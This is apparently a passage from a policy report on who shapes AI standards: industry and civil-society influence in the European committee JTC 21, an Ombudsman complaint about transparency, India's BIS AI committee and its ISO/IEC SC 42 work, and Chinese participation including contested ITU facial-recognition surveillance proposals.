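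That is a good argument against banning interested parties. It does much less to justify keeping their affiliations private, because a Microsoft engineer could contribute just as much if a public list showed who employed them. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards.

The groups with less money do hold some important posts. Small Business Standards convenes JTC 21's Working Group 2, which deals with risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, with ANEC as co-chair. ANEC also has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. Other participants include the children's-rights group 5Rights, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the non-profit Algorithm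 Audit. The Commission considers civil society far more involved here than in other areas of product safety, and Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees thought the few civil-society experts were making a difference in the working groups.

Small Business Standards has real influence over three of the main standards because it convenes Working Group 2, but it also represents companies, though smaller ones. The four funded organisations cannot vote on the finished draft. If a mirror committee dominated by industry rejects a clause they won in the working group, they have to rely on the Commission's review or on a formal objection from a government or the European Parliament.

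The Commission's presence is the strongest check during drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is applied. They advise on the law and warn early about drafts that would fail the final review, but they do not write the standards or vote. The Commission also does the final review itself. It previously used the consultancy EY to assess draft standards, but EY has clients in the industry and staff in JTC 21.

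### What is left for states outside Europe

Of the 143 people whom Corporate Europe Observatory found in JTC 21, four, or about 3%, currently work for Huawei. The company also belongs to the French and British mirror committees, so it can argue for a position that becomes France's vote, although China has no vote. Whether this helps the Chinese state depends on how closely Huawei's commercial aims match the government's, which JTC 21's public record does not show. Companies from India or Brazil could use the same route if they had a European branch, could pay the membership fee and had someone to attend.

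In SC 42, too, at least one of the most senior officers works for a company from a country other than the one the officer is listed under. The founding resolution lists the committee's chair under the United States, but Corporate Europe Observatory identified the chair as a vice-president of Huawei's research arm. It also found employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA among the convenors.

The more practical way for a government to influence European standards is through ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC give priority to international work that meets European legal needs, and 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are adopted directly from international ones. If an Indian or Chinese editor shapes an ISO/IEC standard that JTC 21 then adopts, the editor's wording could gain legal effect in the EU.

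AI is a harder case than most because a harmonised standard must contain firm requirements. An expert who works in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42's documents often contain only recommendations. SC 42's concept of risk also centres on the organisation, whereas the Act focuses on risks to people's health, safety and rights. The technical report that Uganda's expert edits has no requirements, so it could not serve as a harmonised standard. Even so, the Commission expects some international standards to qualify, partly because European experts helped write them with EU law in mind.

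Some European critics of industry want to narrow this route. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed letting the Commission require that a standard be drafted only within the European system, without ISO or IEC. BEUC cited European values and inclusiveness. The change would probably help consumer groups that cannot afford to follow both SC 42 and the European committee, but it would also remove the main way for non-European governments to influence the text.

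### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It based its legal case on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards that two non-profits had requested, because people should have free access to the law. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if the standards are law, the process of writing them should be open too.

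The group had already asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on affiliation. However, five officials in the AI Office unit can open JTC 21's folders on the online platform, and the Commission had said in January that the organisers upload minutes there after each meeting. Whether the Commission held the minutes therefore depended largely on whether being able to open a document counts as holding it. The answer on affiliations was more straightforward, because the platform records only the national body that appointed each expert. The group did not use its right to ask the Commission to reconsider.

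The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September, put detailed questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). The Commission accepted the duty to monitor and the duty to disclose standards that form part of EU law. But it argued that following a standard brings no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it, so a draft has no legal effect and the 2024 judgment does not apply. It also argued that minutes and contributions never become law, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

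Under this argument, the public gains access only once the choices are final, and even then the published text would not show who had argued for which clause. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, pursued the matter in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and called for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

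Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives the reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it is working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho still stressed that the procedures for writing such standards should be transparent and suggested several ways the Commission could encourage this, a request repeated two days later in the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

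The Ombudsman's remit covers EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. The finding therefore clears the Commission's supervision but doesn't establish whether industry dominates JTC 21. Anjinho's suggestions are not binding. The Commission's 2025 request already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how well small firms and societal groups are represented. A future request could also ask for affiliations, though the two organisations would have to accept it.

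## India: the Bureau of Indian Standards and its AI committee

In 2024 India and China were the only non-Western countries with more than one project editor in SC 42. India's editors come through the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), which represents the country in ISO and IEC. BIS is part of the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution (IANS, *Pralhad Joshi to preside over World Standards Day 2025 celebrations*, 2025) and operates under a 2016 act of parliament. It also certifies and tests products. Its 350 technical committees maintain more than 22,500 standards (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Standardization in Emerging Technologies*, 2024).

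One of those committees, LITD 30, covers AI and big data (LITD is the code for the electronics and IT division). It is India's mirror committee for SC 42, where India is a P-member, so LITD 30 has to produce a position on every ballot.

BIS marks the committee's papers "For BIS Use Only" but has put many of them on its website, including agendas, minutes and attendance sheets from 2023 and 2024. The papers list the people who propose comments and their organisations. Neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 publishes anything comparable, so India's part in the drafting is unusually easy to check.

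### Who sits on the committee

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* has 43 entries. Most are organisations, which can each send several people. BIS gives 11 entries no category and lists two more as "technologist". The second count in the table assigns those 13 to categories based on what they are. It also reclassifies the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that BIS counts as industry.

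| Type of member | BIS's count | Second count |
|---|---|---|
| Academic institutions | 7 | 10 |
| Central ministries and departments | 6 | 7 |
| Experts in a personal capacity | 6 | 6 |
| Companies | 5 | 12 |
| Industry associations | 3 | 3 |
| Government research bodies | 2 | 2 |
| Technologists | 2 | 0 |
| State governments | 1 | 1 |
| Non-profit institutes and think tanks | 0 | 2 |
| Consumer groups | 0 | 0 |
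| Regulators | 0 | 0 |
| Unclassified | 11 | 0 |

Companies make up 28% of the Indian committee's members on the second count. In JTC 21, 55% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory identified came from corporations and consultancies, so on paper the Indian committee leans much more towards government and universities.

Four of the six experts listed in a personal capacity are less independent than that description implies. One is the committee's secretary, a BIS official. Two are also listed under Infosys and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and the fourth represented Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) in 2024.

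LITD 30 has no consumer group, although BIS belongs to the consumer ministry. According to the Odisha News Times' *Bureau of Indian Standards hosts 15th Plenary meeting of Technical Committee* (2025), BIS's director general, Pramod Kumar Tiwari, said in April 2025 that it had strengthened its partnerships with regulators and consumer bodies for work on AI standards. Those partnerships had not led to seats on LITD 30. BIS does not seem to exclude civil society in practice, though. In *Participation in the meeting of BIS LITD 17*, Grover describes joining a meeting of the sister committee on information security for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, and helping to lead an international study of AI's impact on privacy.

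Half of the 12 companies are Indian arms of foreign groups. ABB, Intel and Philips are members, while Google, Hewlett Packard and Schneider Electric are special invitees. LITD 30 normally takes an applicant as an invitee first and decides on membership after seeing what it contributes. Google has been an invitee since May 2024, and its representative is now a manager for international standards. Apple, IBM, Qualcomm and KPMG were also invitees at some point in 2024, but none is on the current list.

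The committee has been somewhat cautious about whom it admits. In September 2024 it asked four applicant organisations, including Qualcomm, to send at least one technical person. A month later it accepted six of eight requests. One of the two it refused came from SESEI, a European project that promotes European standards in India.

The biggest change since then is that Kavita Bhatia of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology now chairs LITD 30. Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay, who works on language technology, chaired it throughout 2024, when the ministry had no seat. That October the members agreed to ask the ministry for "active involvement", according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Outcome of 38th Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional committee LITD 30* (2024).

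### How India reaches a vote

The chair of LITD 30 has much of the final say on the committee's position in SC 42 ballots. When SC 42 opens a ballot, LITD 30's member secretary, a BIS official, posts the document on an online portal and sets an internal deadline. For four ballots open in September 2024, that deadline was 9 to 17 days before SC 42's. One of LITD 30's working groups then examines the document and recommends a position. In 2024 there were nine of these groups, roughly matching SC 42's. Most met monthly, and the one on testing met weekly. The full committee decides at its next meeting, and the secretary and chair settle anything still open after that.

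The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Minutes Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) record how a specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning went through this process in September 2024. Sharmistha Dasgupta of the National Informatics Centre, the government's IT agency, presented comments on bias in data labelling and in deployment. The committee agreed with them and added a note with examples of human cognitive bias. Other members had one more day to comment. The secretary would then circulate all the comments until 8 September and finalise them with the chair on 9 September, two days before the ballot closed.

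A named specialist wrote the comments and a full committee approved them, but they came in the second ballot on a nearly finished text. SC 42 published the text the following month, so there was probably little room for new material.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) recorded attendance at the committee's three meetings between April and September 2024. Leaving out two invitees who had only just joined, 14 of the 29 members attended all three and 11 attended one or none. The five companies attended 2.6 meetings on average, compared with 1.5 for the six academic institutions other than the chair's. The Indian Institute of Science and the Telangana state government missed all three but are still listed as members. Under a 2023 BIS directive, membership can end after two consecutive absences, but in practice LITD 30 first asks absentees whether they still want to contribute.

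A few people also do much of the work between meetings. C. Anantaram, who sits in a personal capacity, belonged to six of the nine working groups and ran the one on trustworthiness. Raghavendra Bhat of Intel India belonged to five and ran two, on testing and on computing. Shrikant Bhat of ABB ran the group on applications, so employees of foreign companies ran three of the seven groups that had a named convenor.

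### Twenty-one ballots

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Agenda Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) lists India's answers to 21 recent SC 42 ballots. Eight dealt with administration, such as deadlines, liaison partners and appointments. India supported seven of these, including a third term for SC 42's American chair.

India abstained on the eighth ballot, which concerned working with JTC 21 on AI trustworthiness. Of the ballots listed, this one was the most relevant to whether SC 42's texts would reach European law. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Minutes Thirty Third Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2023), Avik Sarkar had briefed members on the EU's request for standards and suggested a workshop on it. The agenda records no reason for the abstention.

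The other 13 ballots were about documents or new projects. India approved nine, four of them with comments, and abstained on one. It opposed three:

- guidance on training machine-learning models efficiently
- guidance on lightweight AI systems, the South Korean project that the United States had also objected to
- healthcare terminology, the project with a nominated editor from the OECD

India sent comments with the first two votes. The agenda shows none with the third, so that vote may not have counted.

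India failed to stop any of the three projects, just as the Americans and British failed to stop India's own. It then tried to gain some influence over the work, and in September 2024 the member secretary asked for volunteers to join the work on training efficiency and healthcare terminology. In June 2026, ISO listed the training guidance as published and the other two projects as under development.

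According to the minutes of the May 2024 meeting (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), three people were to write India's reasons for opposing the training guidance: Bhattacharyya, Intel's Raghavendra Bhat and Sundar Narayanan of AI Tech Ethics, who was then only an invitee. Intel sells chips for AI, so its employee had a commercial stake in guidance on training efficiency. The minutes don't suggest that Bhat argued for a company position, but a vote from India can depend on the judgement of very few people, some of whom work for foreign firms.

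LITD 30 also sets India's positions at plenaries. Before the Versailles meeting in October 2024, Canada had submitted a paper that mainly asked for a task group to coordinate terminology. LITD 30 decided to support the paper but not to agree to a new group.

### Sending experts

BIS nominates India's experts to SC 42's working groups, and they must belong to a BIS committee. In November 2023 the member secretary set a goal of at least one or two Indian experts on every SC 42 project. The committee later decided to remove registered experts who did not take part or report back. By October 2024 it was also ranking projects as high or medium priority and looking for a designated expert for each.

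LITD 30 approved a delegation of 14 for the Versailles week, with six planning to travel and eight to join online. Nine of the 14 worked for companies: four for TCS, two for Infosys and one each for ABB, Intel and Samsung. Companies supply most of the people who represent India at international meetings, though the committee's membership list may lean towards government and universities.

Delegates then report to the committee. *Indian Delegation -13th plenary meetings of JTC 1/SC 42* (Javed, 2024) describes two days in Seoul with the group on language processing. There, Mohammed Javed of the Indian Institute of Information Technology in Allahabad agreed to write about transparency with a Canadian expert and to prepare a table of evaluation metrics with two Americans. Javed also volunteered as one of SC 42's two liaisons to an ISO committee on documentation. Such work can put text by Indian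 experts into a standard that someone else edits.

### What India has proposed

The September and October 2024 agendas record that LITD 30 had received no new proposals in the weeks since the previous meeting. They also discuss three Indian proposals then before SC 42, and India had already led several others.

| Project | Who led it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24668, managing big-data analytics | Gautam Banerjee, Data Science Foundation | Published 2022 |
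| ISO/IEC 5339, guidance for AI applications | Shrikant Bhat, ABB India | Published 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 42106, benchmarking AI quality | Nisheeth Srivastava, IIT Kanpur | Published July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | Raghavendra Bhat, Intel India | Second final draft, February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570, reliability assessment | C. Anantaram, personal capacity | Working draft, May 2026 |
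| ISO/IEC TS 25569, removing identifying details from data | Srinivas Poosarla, Infosys | Approved project |
| ISO/IEC 25590, quality of generative AI output | Shrikant Bhat, ABB India, and Syed Ahmed, Infosys | Approved project |
| ISO/IEC TS 25864, resilience assessment | India; no name given | Approved project |

The reliability, de-identification and generative AI projects all passed their ballots despite the objections at Versailles.

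Progress after approval has been slow. SC 42 approved the benchmarking report in April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1), and ISO/IEC published it 39 months later as a 21-page overview of whether benchmarks could vary with a system's complexity and context of use (ISO/IEC, 2026). The verification project, registered in July 2022 as number 17847 (ISO/IEC, 2022), has taken longer. After its first final ballot ended in October 2025, the draft went back to the committee (ISO/IEC, 2025), and ISO/IEC registered a second version in February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

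The papers for two of the newer projects are detailed enough to trace Indian wording from proposal to official scope. The Bureau of Indian Standards argued that testing checks whether an AI system's output is correct, whereas reliability is the confidence that the system will run without failure for a stated time, estimated from its failure logs. In May 2024 British and Chinese experts suggested adding "assessment" to the title, and everyone agreed. In September, after Dasgupta suggested calling the document a framework, Anantaram told LITD 30 that it should only provide "methods and mechanisms" for evaluating reliability. The scope in ISO/IEC (2026) contains the same phrase.

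The generative AI project lost more of its original content. India's first outline covered the value of generative AI to everyone involved and a governance mechanism for managing its use. SC 42 made it a study item, and within a year it had become guidance on measuring the quality of what these systems produce, with measures such as hallucination and coherence scores. The title on India's proposal form, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Guidance for Output Data Quality of Generative AI Application*, is almost the same as the one SC 42 now uses. The scope in ISO/IEC (2026) closely follows Syed Ahmed's description to LITD 30, which was to measure the output and then set out what to consider in a given context. The governance part, which would have dealt more with how companies control these systems, is gone.

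So India can get a subject and a scope accepted, and its editors keep some of their own wording. There is little evidence yet of influence beyond that, because in mid-2026 the reliability project was only a working draft and the generative AI project had not reached that stage. Indian staff of ABB and Intel led three of the eight projects in the table, one of them jointly with Infosys, so some of the text may reflect the practice of a Swiss or an American company.

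India could most plausibly claim special knowledge of language data. At the Delhi plenary in April 2025, Abhishek Singh, who runs the government's IndiaAI Mission, called for standards for voice and image data in a country with so many languages. None of the eight projects covers this. SC 42 has a new project on building and maintaining text collections for language processing, but it came out of the group that a French and a South African expert convene, and India's part in it is unclear. India has people in that group, including Javed, and BIS has a separate committee for Indian-language technology, so India could draw on both for a proposal.

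### Copying international standards and writing Indian ones

LITD 30 also decides which of SC 42's publications become Indian Standards. BIS publishes them unchanged, with "IS" in front of the ISO/IEC number. It had published a big-data architecture this way by June 2021, and reports on trustworthiness, use cases and the robustness of neural networks by early 2022.

BIS first circulates the text for public comment, and the committee decides what to do with any comments before publication. ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable management standard, received some. In May 2024 the members approved it "without any changes" and decided to raise the comments with SC 42 instead. Identical adoption leaves them little choice, because any Indian edit would make the text differ from the international one. An Indian company or university that objects to a clause therefore has to wait for SC 42 to revise it.

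Adoption is also selective. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Agenda Thirty Eighth Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) put seven new SC 42 publications before the members. They chose the use cases and the data quality series but not TS 8200, the specification on AI controllability that a Chinese expert edited, although it was the most relevant of the seven to the risk of losing control of an AI system. BIS's note of the meeting gives no reason.

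In December 2025 BIS notified 12 new Indian Standards at once. Kumar (2025), in *New BIS norms for AI, finance, infra*, reported that the AI standards were the most significant of the group, which also covered subjects such as lifts and optical-fibre testing, and that the round brought India into line with the latest ISO and IEC texts.

It is hard to tell how many organisations use these standards. LITD 30 asks members in every agenda to report whether their organisations apply them, but the minutes from November 2023, May 2024 and September 2024 record only that the committee noted the item. Price may be an obstacle for small firms, since BIS gives away standards written in India but sells the ones it copies from ISO and IEC.

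India's adoption of ISO/IEC standards is mostly evidence of other countries' influence. The exceptions are ISO/IEC 24668 and ISO/IEC 5339, which had Indian editors and are now also Indian Standards.

LITD 30 has written little of its own. All five of its standards due for review in 2024–25 were identical copies. Some years earlier, it had decided to draft an Indian standard on levels of specification for AI systems, in parallel with discussions in SC 42, and put Srivastava in charge. That decision appears again in the September and October 2024 agendas, with no sign of progress. Srivastava later edited SC 42's report on benchmarking, so the idea probably ended up there. BIS can write its own standards when it wants to. Its information-security committee produced a two-part Indian standard on data privacy in 2020. India also had its own variant of 5G, called 5Gi.

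Research to support India's own AI standards is at an early stage. In June 2024 BIS gave the Malaviya National Institute of Technology in Jaipur three months to study how AI affects human psychology. In September the member secretary told LITD 30 that the draft repeatedly described the impact as "multifaceted" without establishing that AI had one. The researchers asked for more time twice, the second time because they were still waiting for questionnaire responses.

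The more substantial Indian work on AI comes from the telecom ministry. In 2023 its technical arm, the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems, and it has since worked on one for robustness. Under the fairness standard, an assessor judges the risk of bias, sets thresholds and then tests the system, which is closer to a product test than most of what SC 42 publishes. The standard could have been a strong basis for an Indian proposal, but none of India's SC 42 projects is about fairness.

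### The Delhi plenary and the claim to lead

BIS hosted SC 42's fifteenth plenary at the India Habitat Centre in Delhi in the spring of 2025. The government announced that more than 350 experts from 70 countries had attended and that BIS was "leading the global efforts" to standardise AI. The Odisha News Times printed both statements without attribution, and Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership* repeated the figures. Both articles read like versions of one press release, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

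The attendance figure is higher than the roughly 250 people per plenary that ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported in a plan covering the year of the Delhi meeting. Both could be right, since BIS had wanted a large Indian delegation and held a public workshop that week, and the government may have counted everyone who came to the plenary or the workshop. The figure of 70 countries is harder to accept. SC 42 had 75 members that September, including observers, so nearly all of them would have had to send somebody or join online. The figure may instead be the number of committee members at the time.

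Hosting had some practical value. In October 2024, BIS told LITD 30's members that they would get little out of the plenary unless they joined SC 42's working groups beforehand, and asked them to choose projects by the end of the month. The resilience project, on which India was leading a discussion in Delhi, had been approved by September. BIS also hosted the IEC's general meeting five months after the plenary (The Pioneer, *Bureau of indian standards hosts 89th IEC General Body meeting in India*, 2025).

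The claim to lead goes well beyond what the record supports. India holds none of SC 42's 19 posts. Six of the 49 documents that ISO listed as under development in June 2026 were Indian-led. That 12% share is large for one country among 75 and makes India an important contributor. It would have been hard to predict in 2020, when India had one editor. Nidhi Khare, the top official at the consumer affairs department, was more accurate at the opening in Delhi when she said that India was ready to take on a greater role.

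India's contribution is weakest where SC 42 comes closest to setting safety requirements. Three of the 49 documents form a series on functional safety, which deals with AI in equipment whose failure could injure people, and the first part contains requirements. In November 2023 LITD 30 registered one expert, Amit Sata of the Marwadi Education Foundation in Rajkot, for the international group that writes the series. In 2024 LITD 30's own working group on the subject had no convenor and four member organisations, including Google and Qualcomm as invitees.

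## China: international posts, ITU proposals and national AI safety rules

More than 100 Chinese experts have registered with SC 42, about one in eight of the total. By the end of 2025 they had led six of the committee's published documents, while Indian experts had led two. China also writes many more AI standards of its own, and companies must follow some of them. In the ITU, Chinese firms have won approval for several surveillance standards, but their facial recognition proposal, which drew the most criticism, failed.

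Much of what outsiders know about the Chinese committees comes from the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China (SESEC), a project that the European Commission and the European standards bodies help fund. SESEC mostly reports what Chinese officials present at meetings. Its accounts of working-group arguments are more revealing because the officials have less control over those.

### Who acts for China

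The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the country's market regulator, represents China in ISO and IEC. Its AI subcommittee, also numbered SC 42, is the mirror committee for the international SC 42. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is under the industry ministry, hosts the secretariat. In July 2025 the subcommittee had 62 expert members, 602 member companies and 27 working groups, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). By comparison, India's committee has 43 entries in all.

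CESI also leads the working group that handles China's business in SC 42, with deputy leaders from Tsinghua University and the telecoms company ZTE. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* lists Sun Ning as the contact person, probably the same person as Ning Sun, who convenes SC 42's group on computational approaches. If so, CESI, a state institute, both organises the Chinese position and supplies China's convenor.

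A national coordinating group plans China's system of AI standards and assigns each subject to a committee. The cybersecurity committee, TC260, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and writes the rules on data protection, content and AI security that affect companies most directly.

Companies do much of the international work. In April 2026 CESI brought together more than 30 senior people from Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime, ZTE and other organisations to discuss it, with officials from three ministries. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes a division of labour in which Huawei reported on SC 42, a state telecoms research academy on the ITU, and Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols.

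### What the state wants

Xi Jinping told ISO's general assembly in 2016 that standards had become the "universal language of the world" (message reprinted in SESEC 2026). *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, by the think tank New America, attributes the Chinese government's interest in standards to economic gain and national prestige.

The industry ministry's 2024 guidelines called for China to publish at least 50 national and sector standards for AI and take part in at least 20 international ones by 2026. Neither target is demanding. The Chinese subcommittee counted 83 national and 53 sector standards published by July 2025, although some may predate the guidelines. A country with experts in every SC 42 working group can also claim to take part in 20 projects without writing much of any of them.

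The subcommittee's own plans are more ambitious. In July 2025 it aimed to submit more proposals to SC 42, turn Chinese standards into international ones, and take leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also wanted other countries to adopt Chinese AI benchmarks, including frameworks for evaluating artificial general intelligence.

The Chinese state supports participation mainly by organising it. The Chinese subcommittee recruited 23 new SC 42 experts in 2024, bringing the total to 106, and holds regular workshops on international work. CESI's staff provide continuity that a delegation of company employees would lack.

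Officials also want China to depend less on foreign standards. Yang Lei of CESI told members in December 2025 that Chinese AI had long relied on chips, models and test methods from abroad, but was moving to a "closed-loop" system in which domestic suppliers provide all three (SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025)). The two aims are compatible, because test methods that suit Chinese chips would help those chips sell abroad if ISO and IEC adopted them.

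### China's projects in SC 42

SESEC's December 2025 report lists 11 Chinese-led projects in SC 42, six of them published. India had led or was leading eight by mid-2026. The table sorts the Chinese projects by subject.

| Subject | Published by December 2025 | Under development in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing methods and hardware | TR 24372, computational approaches; TR 17903, machine-learning devices | TS 42112, efficient training |
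| Performance measurement | TS 4213, classification | 4213, classification and three other tasks |
| Data, models and architecture | 5259-4, data quality processes; 5392, knowledge engineering | 25623, describing models; 25872-1, adding knowledge to pretrained models |
| Control and risk | TS 8200, controllability | TS 25568, risks in generative AI |

Only two of the 11 deal mainly with safety. TS 8200 covers the controllability of automated AI systems, and TS 25568 will give guidance on the risks of generative AI. Both are technical specifications, not full standards, and TS 25568 will recommend measures without requiring them. The other nine set no limit on what an AI system may do, but they could affect safety indirectly, since poor data or a misleading performance score can hide a dangerous fault.

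The concentration on computing reflects China's post. The Chinese-convened group's plan for the year from autumn 2025 included five existing projects, three of which are on SESEC's list. One is the guidance on efficient training that India opposed, which ISO has since published. Another, on adding knowledge to pretrained models, is due to become a series.

Chinese proposals do not always meet resistance. In April 2024 the members unanimously sent the broader version of 4213 to a ballot, with Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States nominated as co-editors. Six months later the American and British delegations objected to the project on describing models, whose only editor was Chinese. Sharing the editorship may have helped the first proposal, which also had an easier start because it built on an existing specification.

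Some of the Chinese-led documents are likely to influence other committees. At the same April meeting, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 approved requests to mark 13 documents as "horizontal", meaning they should serve as a common base for other ISO and IEC work. Three of the 13, on data quality processes, knowledge engineering and machine-learning devices, were Chinese-led. SC 42's joint group on health is also considering whether hospitals and other health users need requirements beyond the generative AI guidance.

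The number of posts China holds is unclear. SC 42's list from September 2025 gives it one, the convenorship of the computing group, and names an American as convenor of the data group. SESEC's report three months later lists Chinese convenors for both groups and a Chinese secretary for the computing group. The data group may have changed convenors in between. Its convenorship was not among the four that members filled in October 2024 for 2025–2027, so it may have come up for renewal in late 2025. But SESEC was relaying a Chinese presentation and may have repeated a mistake in it.

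### Facial recognition at the ITU

The ITU suits Chinese companies better than SC 42 does. European and North American companies dominate the IETF, the IEEE and 3GPP. In the ITU, companies from other regions tend to lead the drafting, and governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the resulting standards as policy, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

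That report, from December 2019, used leaked documents to show that ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and surveillance of cities and vehicles. ITU's *proposed new work item on requirements for face recognition systems* (2017) shows that China Telecom had already proposed a facial-recognition project and supplied a first text in September 2017. That November, the ITU registered a project with a very similar title, which almost certainly grew out of the proposal.

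The draft required a database to store features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. Critics objected that the proposals included use cases and data requirements, which they said went beyond technical specifications into policy. Mehwish Ansari of the human-rights group Article 19 said that ITU meetings had almost no experts on human rights, consumer protection or data protection.

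Standards for facial recognition also have ordinary uses. Cameras and software from different makers need common file formats, and police use the technology to find missing people. Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019) noted these uses, but also reported the fear that Chinese companies would present an ITU standard as UN approval for products they had developed to surveil Uighurs. China had already built systems that identify race from facial features.

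Supporters of the ITU's draft requirements for face recognition in visual surveillance systems expected to finish the draft by the end of 2019 and send it through a fast approval process. In March 2020, the ITU moved it to a slower process, in which a single government can hold up a text. In April 2021, 19 European states and the EU proposed ending the project (ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021)), and the United Kingdom separately proposed deleting it. The study group agreed to stop work that month, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017).

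European opposition probably decided the outcome, since a text taking the slower route could hardly pass with 20 governments against it. No state from Africa, Asia or Latin America signed either proposal. Other surveillance standards passed with much less attention.

| ITU text | Listed supporters or editors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in visual surveillance | Editors Doudou Hu and Yuan Zhang | Stopped April 2021 |
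| Smart street lights | China Mobile, ZTE, Fiberhome, China's industry ministry, Egypt, NIIR | Approved June 2019 |
| Ultra-high-definition surveillance cameras on 5G | Huawei, China Telecom, China Mobile, Dahua, CESI | Approved December 2022 |
| Big data, cloud platforms and system architecture for visual surveillance (three texts) | None listed | Completed March 2019 |
| Vehicle recognition in video surveillance | The two facial-recognition editors and Guqiao Zhu | Under study since 2018 |

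ITU's *Requirements for IMT-2020 ultra-high definition surveillance camera* (2022) had five supporters, all of them Chinese. ITU's *Requirements and functional architecture of smart street light service* (2019) had Egypt's support as well. A source close to the ITU told the Financial Times that ZTE's street-light product closely matched the proposed standard. Both texts took the fast route, which has a short comment period, so governments had little time to notice them and object.

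Some of the approved standards could also be harmful. ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) covers searching video, detecting events and predicting what will happen next. A city could build most of a surveillance network to these standards and add facial recognition separately. The vehicle-recognition project has continued for more than five years after its sister project ended, but the ITU gave it low priority (ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems*).

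### Why some governments adopt ITU texts

Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the Financial Times that African states tend to accept the standards China and the ITU put forward because they lack the resources to write their own. ITU recommendations are voluntary, but a ministry that copies one into a regulation or tender gets a finished text with the authority of a UN agency.

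A country's purchases can determine which standards it uses before any regulator considers the question. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards. Uganda, for instance, bought a camera system with facial recognition from Huawei. Replacing such a system with equipment that follows another standard is expensive.

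Cai and Guan (2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describe a similar situation for AI rules in general. In *The Differentiated Global South*, they argue that many states choose among outside frameworks while short of capital, technology and institutions. They count China's digital cooperation, EU regulation and American technology among the outside influences.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is thin. Neither Wingfield nor Duesterberg named a country that had turned a specific ITU surveillance text into law, and a buyer of Huawei cameras may never have read one. The equipment's effect is easier to see than the standard's, and China could export the equipment without ITU approval. That approval probably matters most in a tender, where a Chinese bidder can claim to meet an international standard that it helped write.

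### National rules and how they become binding

Chinese national standards come in three main types. GB standards are mandatory, GB/T standards are voluntary, and GB/Z documents give technical guidance on subjects not ready for a standard. The voluntary standards can still have considerable force. New America described the Chinese standards that support policy as closer to regulation, because they fill in the details of higher-level laws and auditors can check companies against them.

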